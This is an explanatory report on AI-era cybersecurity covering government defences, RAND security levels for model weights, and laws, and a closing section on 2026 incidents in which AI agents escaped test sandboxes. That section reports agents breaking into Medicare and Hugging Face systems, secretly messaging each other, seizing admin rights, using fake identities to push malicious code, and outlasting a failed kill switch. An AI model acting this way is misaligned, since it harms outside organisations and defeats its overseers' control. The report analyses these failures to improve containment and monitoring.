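State and local governments run elections, courts, schools and many water systems, usually with less money than the federal government has. Deloitte, a consulting firm that sells security services to governments, surveys the states' chief information security officers jointly with their professional association. In the 2026 edition, 22% said their cybersecurity budgets had risen by 6% or more between 2023 and 2024. US prices rose by about 3% in that time, so a 6% rise bought about 3% more. These budgets predate the jump in AI hacking ability, and the figure doesn't cover spending since then.

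The share of officers who were very or extremely confident that they could protect public data fell from 48% in 2022 to 22% in 2026. They had even less confidence in the security of local governments and universities, with 63% "not very confident", up from 35%. The study was published on 27 April 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so most officers probably answered before the announcement, and the fall in confidence had other causes. Low confidence can also be a good sign if officers have become more realistic about what they can defend.

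About a fifth of state governments are moving towards providing monitoring and emergency help for towns, schools and hospitals as well as for themselves. Deloitte recommends this approach and would presumably be hired for some of the work.

#### The UK trial

The strongest evidence that a government can use frontier AI to defend itself comes from a small British trial. *When AI leaves the lab* describes how staff from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used frontier models to search the government's published code for flaws. They made 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let attackers skip a login, see private data or run their own programs on government machines. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

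One critical flaw was in the code for an important government digital service. The code is open source, so outsiders can suggest changes and comment on other people's suggestions. A safeguard stopped outsiders' suggestions from running automatically, but nobody had applied it to comments. An outsider could therefore write a comment so that part of it would run as a command on the machine that builds the software. From there, an attacker might have stolen access keys and approved malicious changes to the service. Ordinary scanning tools tend to miss this kind of mistake because each part works as intended and only the combination is dangerous.

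The nine organisations spent £13,000 on tokens to produce 407 findings, or about £32 per finding. That excludes the salaries of staff, who checked the important results by hand and probably cost much more. Some of the findings were already known and had other protections in place. A fairer measure of the benefit would be the number of serious, previously unknown flaws found per week of staff time, compared with what the same people could have found using ordinary tools.

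A government without access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's restricted models could probably copy most of the trial's method with a publicly available one. In the trial, many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well when people gave them narrow tasks in a well-designed sequence. One team had six AI agents check each other's work in turn, and one agent downgraded a finding after confirming that a backup mechanism was in place.

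It is much less clear that the results would carry over to the systems the auditors worried about. The teams looked only at public code, which had been checked extensively before publication. A 25-year-old benefits system may have no readable documentation and nobody left who understands it, and its owners may be afraid to change anything. Its flaws might be easy to find but very hard to fix. The government plans a second phase that will cover more departments and include unpublished code, which should provide better evidence.

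In April, Jarvis asked AI companies to work with the government on systems that could protect the country's most critical networks by finding and fixing vulnerabilities autonomously, according to a UK Government announcement. Jarvis called this a "generational endeavour". The NCSC's Dave Chismon still regards safe autonomous defence as an unsolved problem, and in the trial a person decided what to do about every important finding. So far, the government has asked industry to help build autonomous systems but has demonstrated only a month of supervised scanning.

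### What CSIS would add

CSIS gives a longer list of what the US still lacks. It supports the 30-day review, but thinks the government should require it for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power and publish the criteria. Reviewers would test each model for 10 to 15 dangerous skills, including hacking, and the same number of worrying behaviours, such as evading oversight.

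A threshold based on computing power lets a developer know before training starts whether a model will need a review, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. CSIS itself says that individual abilities rise unevenly and that nobody can predict which will jump, which may be why Mythos Preview was so much better at hacking than its predecessor. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability directly, but only after somebody decides to submit a model. The two would work better together if the government used computing power to choose which models to test and the benchmark to choose which ones need extra precautions.

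CSIS also proposes a new research centre that would work with CISA to collect reports of breaches, remove the victims' names and publish trends every quarter. Agencies have given few figures for AI-assisted attacks, so even a rough but consistent count would be an improvement. It would also help show whether defence spending was making any difference.

CSIS asks Congress to help organisations that cannot pay for their own protection, such as small businesses, local utilities and volunteer software projects, through funding and a law that requires or rewards regular searches for flaws. No single US agency is responsible for securing critical infrastructure, which is divided into 16 sectors with different rules, and the clearinghouse does not change that.

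Google's charitable arm paid for the CSIS work, and people from Google were among those who commented on it. Google sells AI and security services, so it could profit from a plan to put AI into every organisation's defences. But it also develops frontier models, so a compulsory review with published criteria would restrict it too.

Congress would have to pass or pay for most of these proposals. Government purchasing is an exception, because the executive branch already decides what software it buys. CSIS suggests that the executive branch draw up minimum security requirements with the help of Project Glasswing's members and apply them to everything federal agencies and their contractors buy, starting six months after the requirements are ready. Software makers rarely maintain a separate, less secure version for other customers, so a town council or dental practice that bought the same product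 would get much of the benefit.

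## How AI developers protect their models from theft

Restricted release and government review do not limit what a thief does with a stolen model. In late 2026, outside assessors thought that OpenAI and Anthropic could keep out most criminals but not a capable state.

### What thieves can take

Thieves can steal a model's weights, its training methods, or access to the model. Developers can do more about some of these losses than others after the theft.

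Access is the easiest to take back, because the developer can close the account. But the developer can't take back answers the model has already given, and a competitor can use those for distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies' September warning concerned six companies based in China and four families of US models: Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) says that people who distil a model try to learn how it reasons as well as what it answers.

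Stolen training methods can save a thief a lot of computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing power to match its rival. Stealing the rival's methods would let it catch up, and it could use them in every later model, but it would still need chips, data and skilled engineers.

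Someone who steals a model's weights gets a finished model without paying to train it, and needs only the hardware to run it. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

The theft of model weights is also the hardest loss to undo. Developers can reset passwords, and secret methods lose value as other people discover them, but nobody can recall a file from a thief's computer. Stolen weights do go out of date. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download an equally good model within that time. Until then, the thief can use an ability that most defenders lack, without safeguards, and a few months may be enough to do serious damage.

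Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some methods matter more strategically than any single model, because they help a rival build frontier models for years. That is a good argument about competition between companies or countries, but weights matter more for the danger of attacks in the next few months, because a thief can use them immediately.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of this problem use a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which is based partly on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary, such as exploiting unpatched software or using a stolen password. Others include bribery, blackmail, planting a spy among job applicants, tampering with equipment before delivery, and an armed break-in. Attackers have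 already used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real targets.

Any one of these routes may be enough to steal a model. A developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights if an attacker bribes an engineer or finds a second copy on a less secure server.

RAND then divided attackers into five classes by their staff, time and money, and asked experts which routes each class could use. They judged eight of the 38 routes infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for states. Each security level is the protection a developer needs against the attacker class with the same number, and includes everything from the levels below.

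| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-factor authentication, regular updates, access limits |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests, staff always on call |
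| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Very restricted access to weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely separate network, constant supervision of visitors and staff, eight independent layers |

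SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practices that any technology company could follow. They don't protect against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a developer at SL2.

At SL3, the developer has to assume an attacker may already be inside. Researchers therefore work with the weights through a program that runs the model and returns results but never lets them copy the weights. The developer also reduces the number of people with access. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

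At SL4, the developer can no longer rely on ordinary software to enforce its rules, because a state may have several zero-days for it. One alternative is to physically limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, so a low limit can greatly slow a theft. Copying a two-terabyte file would take about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second, 23 days at one megabyte a second, and more than six years at ten kilobytes a second. Compressing the file would shorten these times.

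Ordinary answers are much smaller. A connection limited to one megabyte per second could still carry about 250 answers per second, at 1,000 tokens each, which may be plenty for a research team. A public service with hundreds of millions of users would need a far higher limit, and a thief could use that capacity too. This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, with some considering them extremely useful and cheap and others considering them ineffective and very disruptive.

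SL5 would require developers to keep weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. In 2024 RAND judged this level "currently not possible" and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The lower end of the scale is more reliable than the upper end. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

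AI may also have made RAND's scale outdated. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest test network cost $168, so the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest attackers would pay for nearly six such runs. Amateurs can't yet carry out such attacks, because the public version has safeguards, and the test network had nobody watching for intruders. But if an equally capable open-weight model appears, one person with a small budget could attempt what used to take a team. A developer might then need RAND's SL3 or SL4 measures to stop the attackers RAND assigned to SL2.

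### Protecting training methods

A training method may fit into a few sentences, which makes it harder to guard than a file of several terabytes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, say that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

After consulting 20 experts, researchers extended the 2024 scale to cover methods and listed 44 routes a thief could take. Most come from the earlier list, but six are new, and several of those involve nothing more technical than watching a researcher's screen, getting an employee to talk, or hiring a former employee. The experts considered spying through people the most serious threat. They also thought even the weakest attackers could use some routes, because these depend on the developer's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill.

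The main defence is compartmentalisation, where each employee knows only what the job requires. If five teams each know one part of a training process, a thief who recruits one employee learns only that employee's part. But an engineer who doesn't know what the other teams are doing may repeat their failed experiments or miss the cause of a bug. The developer's own AI tools can also undermine compartmentalisation. For example, a coding assistant with access to all the company's code may reveal parts of it to an employee who isn't allowed to see them.

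The two lower levels for methods place little burden on a company, and the third is probably manageable for an ordinary business. At the top two, a developer might have to restrict its researchers' travel and conversations and vet them as a government would. A company could reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods if it thinks the weights are the likelier target. Protecting methods more strongly than weights makes less sense, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods.

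### The SL5 standard

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first draft of a technical standard for the highest security level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together AI companies, data centre operators and government security specialists. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, but that doesn't mean their companies endorse the draft or have promised to follow it.

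The draft adds requirements to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. The additions fall into ten families, covering areas such as access, staff, suppliers, buildings and communications. The protected network would have no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights would sit in even more isolated "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. Two authorised people would have to be present in the most sensitive areas at all times. Researchers could not freely write and run code next to the weights, because every program would first have to be tested and digitally signed.

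Thiergart and colleagues start with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. A developer can install new software in a week but can't easily add shielding against stray radio signals to a finished data centre. AI chips lack some necessary protections, and a chip company that has finalised its next design can't add them until the following one. The developer would also have to find and vet people for the most sensitive jobs.

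The target date is 2028 or 2029, about when some developers expect AI to do most of their research. A model's main value may then come from its work inside the company. That would make an isolated network more practical, since a model that never serves customers doesn't need an internet connection. It would also make theft more damaging, because the thief would get a model that can do most of a developer's research.

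The SL5 Task Force aims to make Security Level 5 (SL5) an option that AI developers could put into effect within three to six months of deciding to, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force thinks that on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

Some problems have no agreed solution. Nobody can yet reliably detect training data that an attacker has secretly altered to influence a model. Requiring large transfers to go by disk may make it impossible to spread training across several sites, as developers increasingly do. Private companies may also be unable to vet their staff well enough to find a spy trained by a foreign government.

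### Where developers stand

The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that Gladstone AI, a company that advises US agencies, had found very weak protections at some leading AI developers after speaking to insiders. Insiders can know about problems that outsiders would not see, but those unhappy with their employer's security may also be the most willing to talk.

In the newest estimate, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with security assessments of the companies (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither fully met SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

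That objection is reasonable. An outsider may find an exposed server or a careless supplier, but can't see how many employees have access to the weights or whether anyone checks the logs. So the assessments are better evidence that the companies have weaknesses than that they are at a particular security level.

Other accounts give slightly different ratings. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below SL3, while ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) places them at SL3 or slightly below. Both articles repeat the Financial Times report, so they add no new evidence. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of developers' internal models, describes frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3.

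#### What the companies say

According to Faisal, Anthropic acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It treated sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current protections. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers, and that it was investing heavily in doing so.

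A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, so this is stronger evidence than an anonymous estimate. It may also explain why some assessors put Anthropic slightly below SL3. RAND's third class of attackers includes insiders such as a senior member of the research team. If Anthropic counts such a person as a "sophisticated insider", its protections don't fully meet SL3, even if they keep out criminals.

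Anthropic's promise to invest heavily in security is hard for outsiders to check unless they know which security level it is aiming for, by when, and who will confirm that it got there. The *Risk Report* includes a section on the security of model weights, but readers have to take the company's word for its internal practices. Publishing every detail would help attackers. A trusted assessor with full access could solve much of this problem by publishing which level the company has reached and when, without explaining how the defences work.

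OpenAI pays outside researchers to find flaws, which occasionally gives the public a glimpse of its defences. It has also reportedly hired from the CIA. Strider is a company that sells intelligence about state espionage. Its head, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, thinks states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. RAND's requirements for SL4 include experience with intelligence agencies, so OpenAI's hires are a relevant step, but a few such hires can't make up for missing hardware or poorly designed buildings.

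### Known thefts and break-ins

The publicly known incidents range from the leak of whole models to a harmless test:

| When | What outsiders got | What the developer could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Private information about OpenAI's technology, from its internal messages | Close the gap, but not recover the information |
| 2023 and 2024 | The weights of models from Meta and the French company Mistral | Nothing, because copies had spread |
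| April 2026 | Use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Cut off access |
| July 2026 | Access to OpenAI's private code, in a security test | Fix the weaknesses that the testers reported |

The Meta and Mistral leaks show why the loss of model weights is the hardest kind to undo. Those leaks did little lasting harm because far better models are now free to download. A leak of a current frontier model would be much more serious because such a model can do things that no open-weight model can.

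*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced the model's restricted release. The group could use the model but apparently didn't get the weights, so Anthropic could stop it. The incident is more worrying than its consequences suggest, because the restriction failed on the first day. Each supplier that a developer gives access to is another company it has to rely on to protect the model.

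The OpenAI test became public in September 2026. Researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's systems and reach its private code (International Business Times, *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI*, 2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Private code can contain valuable training methods, so thieves with the same access might have done considerable damage. But the reports don't describe the testers reaching any model weights, which a developer should protect much more strictly than its code.

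None of these sources describes a confirmed theft of weights from OpenAI or Anthropic, but that is only mildly reassuring. RAND's researchers say that the most capable hacking groups often stay in a network for years before anyone notices, and many national security experts told them that the public never hears about most such attacks. A state that had copied a model would also have strong reason to keep the theft secret while using the model.

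### Why developers underinvest

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies' spending on security did not match what they say about the risks. Part of the explanation is that attacks using a stolen model would mostly harm other organisations.

Strict security also slows research, which gives AI developers another reason to limit it. For example, a developer six months ahead of its nearest rival would lose 1.2 months of progress in a year, or a fifth of its lead, if security controls slowed its work by 10%. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the controls are worth it to the company only if they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. A smaller reduction could still be well worth it for everyone else, because a theft would harm them too.

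A developer that adopts security controls alone falls behind its rivals, which would not happen if every company adopted the same controls. The news site ynet also warns that stronger security could be very expensive for the companies.

*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that US developers should not push the frontier until they are secure against states. Developers often justify moving fast by saying they have to stay ahead of China, but Harjas replies that a lead is worth little if China can steal it. However, if SL5 is two or three years away, a developer that waited for it could lose its lead without any theft. The argument is stronger for SL3 and SL4, where companies could make progress sooner and lose much less time.

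#### Government help

Government help is easiest to justify for jobs that companies can't do themselves. A company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but an intelligence agency may be the only one to know that the applicant has met a foreign spy. Agencies can also tell developers which attackers are targeting them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5.

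Closer government involvement has drawbacks. Government clearance could exclude many foreign researchers, on whom AI companies rely heavily. Officials could also gain more influence over which models a company builds and who gets to use them, a concern that grew after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Taxpayers would help protect some of the world's most valuable companies, which could afford to pay for much of this themselves. Governments are also not always good at keeping secrets. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security includes several US intelligence agencies.

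A limited arrangement would avoid most of these problems. Agencies could share warnings, help vet the few people with direct access to weights, and test the defences, while the companies paid for their own buildings and hardware. Neuberger thinks governments should go further and require developers to do more.

### What the law requires

Current laws mostly require developers to describe their security and report serious incidents. None of the four main sets of rules below requires them to reach a particular RAND security level.

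California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a government stole a model and used it for spying, the developer might therefore never have to report the theft under this part of the law.

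New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is a small sum for companies of this size, so the risk of bad publicity may influence them more.

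Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor with access to a company's systems could check things that RAND's assessors apparently could not, such as how many people can reach the weights.

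The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cyber security. Its July 2025 code of practice gives them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories have to state which attackers their security should stop, and these must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. Signatories also have to report a serious cyber security breach involving a model within five days. The code explicitly counts the theft of weights as such a breach, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

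The EU's rule on theft is therefore the most useful of the four for finding out whether a model has been stolen, provided that the developer notices. Illinois's audits could reveal weaknesses before a theft, but how much they reveal will depend on the standard the auditors use. If they check only whether a company follows its own framework, and that framework excludes state attackers, the company could pass every year without being able to keep those attackers out.

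## How AI agents are contained during development and testing

AI developers have to protect their models from theft and also keep them from reaching other people's computers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and AISI each had agents reach outside systems during training or testing.

### What a contained test needs

Developers test a model's hacking ability before release to learn which safeguards to build. To measure the most the model can do, they switch off many of the filters that customers would meet, because a dangerous model could otherwise score low just by refusing. Training is risky too, because models learn to work as agents by attempting huge numbers of tasks, many of which involve running code that no person has checked.

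Agents work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Its network should have no route to the internet or to the developer's other machines. Any passwords the agent gets should work only inside the test. Software should log every action, and somebody should watch the log during the run and have the authority and the means to stop the run. These protections back each other up. If an agent finds a way onto the internet, for example, a person who notices within a minute can end the run before the agent does much there.

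Fully isolating agents is inconvenient because many tasks need outside software. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through an internet-connected service that OpenAI hosted. In July the agents got out of the sandboxes through that service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### The incidents of 2026

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was researching medical spending, not taking part in a hacking test, and turned to the Medicare site after failing to get unpublished data from another agency. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker,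 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that it reached four government systems. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Nobody noticed the break-in until August, when OpenAI was reviewing old runs because of the Hugging Face incident.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered the most serious break-in. OpenAI's agents went there to look for answers to ExploitGym, the set of 898 exploit tasks described earlier. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages and shared what they discovered. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. Over the next few days the agents combined these with zero-days,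 ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also got into four other outside services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and by 19 July they had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed the scoring software would also check how they got it.

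Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It announced the attack on 16 July and had reported it to the police before knowing who was responsible, as Booth recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the company told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded the installation service until it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

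AISI's own incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models on two test ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

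After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access. It disclosed them within days, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that these models had internet access by accident, so they had not broken out either. Google's and Meta's models also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, according to Martin's September article.

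OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, after tightening its security. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Reaching a chatbot does little damage, but OpenAI admitted that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI's kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

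### Basic mistakes and advanced attacks

The best-documented cases only partly fit Martin's finding that most of the summer's break-ins used basic means. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started with exposed credentials, but they needed several zero-days to get out of OpenAI's sandbox and take over servers. The agent on the Medicare site used no password because it found a flaw in the public part of the site. AISI's agent relied mainly on deception. Removing exposed passwords will therefore stop some agents like these, but probably not the most capable ones.

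The testers' mistakes were more basic than the agents' methods. Anthropic connected models to the internet by accident. AISI did so deliberately, but the law firm Pinsent Masons points out that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags bad behaviour, but used it only on many training runs and not on the tests that went wrong.

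OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It may do less well in the next incident, because OpenAI improved it using lessons from this one. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alarm on 27 June.

Several protections are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. If three independent protections each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. OpenAI's protections were not independent, because it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all of its internal tests. The filters, the monitoring and the usual ChatGPT instructions were therefore all missing at once. OpenAI later found in an experiment that restoring ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software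 could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around the test. Testers can probably tell agents to leave real systems alone without weakening the test, since the score should depend only on the intended target.

Difficult tasks also contributed. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. Correcting such mistakes would help, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Testers also can't drop every unsolved task, because they need those tasks to detect a jump in ability. OpenAI is instead training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task looks impossible.

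Agents in separate runs helped each other in both OpenAI's and AISI's tests, so testers have to isolate agents from one another as well as from the internet. At AISI, one agent posted public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

Some of OpenAI's agents read the messages, reasoned that the hacking was wrong and left without joining in. But good behaviour by most agents is not enough when a developer runs so many. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs. If one run in a hundred million went badly wrong, a billion runs would produce about ten incidents. AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

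### The delay in telling Australia

OpenAI took much longer to report the Medicare break-in than the one at Hugging Face.

| Incident | Agents first got in or tried to | Tester noticed | Tester told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 10 July | 19 July | By 21 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Before publishing its account in August |

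OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone in Australia about the Medicare break-in. Some reports give 84, because it was still 18 June in the US when the agent got in. The company took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to report it there.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but it has since said it should have shared its early findings sooner. Its explanation is weak because the email it finally sent was only five paragraphs long, and a shorter one in August would have let the website's owners start looking for the flaw. OpenAI had moved much faster in July, though by then Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

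The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, checked once a day. Staff read it almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age, and the public learned of it about two weeks after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

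US state laws would not have shortened the wait. New York's law, which sets a 72-hour deadline, was not yet in force. California's, which sets a 15-day deadline, almost certainly did not cover this break-in, because it generally counts the loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured. If both deadlines had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have missed New York's on 15 August and California's on 27 August.

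Even if these laws had applied, they would have required the developer to report only to the state. It could have complied fully without telling a foreign government about a security flaw in that government's website. A reporting deadline also can't start until the developer discovers the incident, so it would not have applied during the first 54 days. The AI safety legislation that the Australian government plans for 2027 could close part of this gap by requiring developers to warn the owner of an affected system within a few days, even if no one has been harmed.

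### Openness and weak practice

The published incidents can be a sign of healthy openness. AISI says it disclosed its own so that others could learn from it. There is some evidence that disclosure helps others learn, since OpenAI's report led Anthropic to look for similar cases and find three. OpenAI also published a 37-page technical report and asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, for an outside analysis, which was 91 pages long. But the two groups examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and June and most of the attack on OpenAI's own cluster.

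Critics consider the testing careless. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* describes a "lax state of safeguards", and experts told Booth that the Hugging Face incident had exposed major gaps in security and monitoring. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to Pinsent Masons, but that is hard to believe because the victim reported the incident to the police before it knew who was responsible. However, OpenAI also advertised its models' abilities when it called its own failure "unprecedented" and "state-of-the-art".

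The critics are right about the summer's testing. OpenAI had monitoring that could have helped but did not use it, and its staff saw warnings and carried on. AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Outsiders know most of this only because the two organisations published it, so ranking developers by how many incidents they have reported would be a mistake. A developer that has reported none may be careful, or it may not have looked. OpenAI found out about the Medicare incident only because it went back through its old runs.

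### What has changed since July

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or tests. After an alert of the most severe kind, staff should pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Accepting that cost is a real commitment, but the cost also gives rivals a reason not to adopt similar monitoring.

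The escape on 20 September showed that these first repairs were incomplete. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. On 23 October it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

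A ban on internet access works only if the barrier enforcing it holds. The agent that escaped in September was already supposed to have no live internet access. Better evidence of containment would come from outside testers who spent weeks trying to break out, using a model at least as strong as the one in training, and published how often they succeeded.

The 35-second halt addresses only the last and shortest part of the problem. In July, nine days passed between the agents' first use of the Hugging Face credentials and the alert that led OpenAI to them. To show that the halt works, OpenAI could run unannounced drills and measure the time from an agent's first forbidden action to the end of the run. Given what reportedly happened to the kill switch in September, some drills should test the halt when part of the system is broken.

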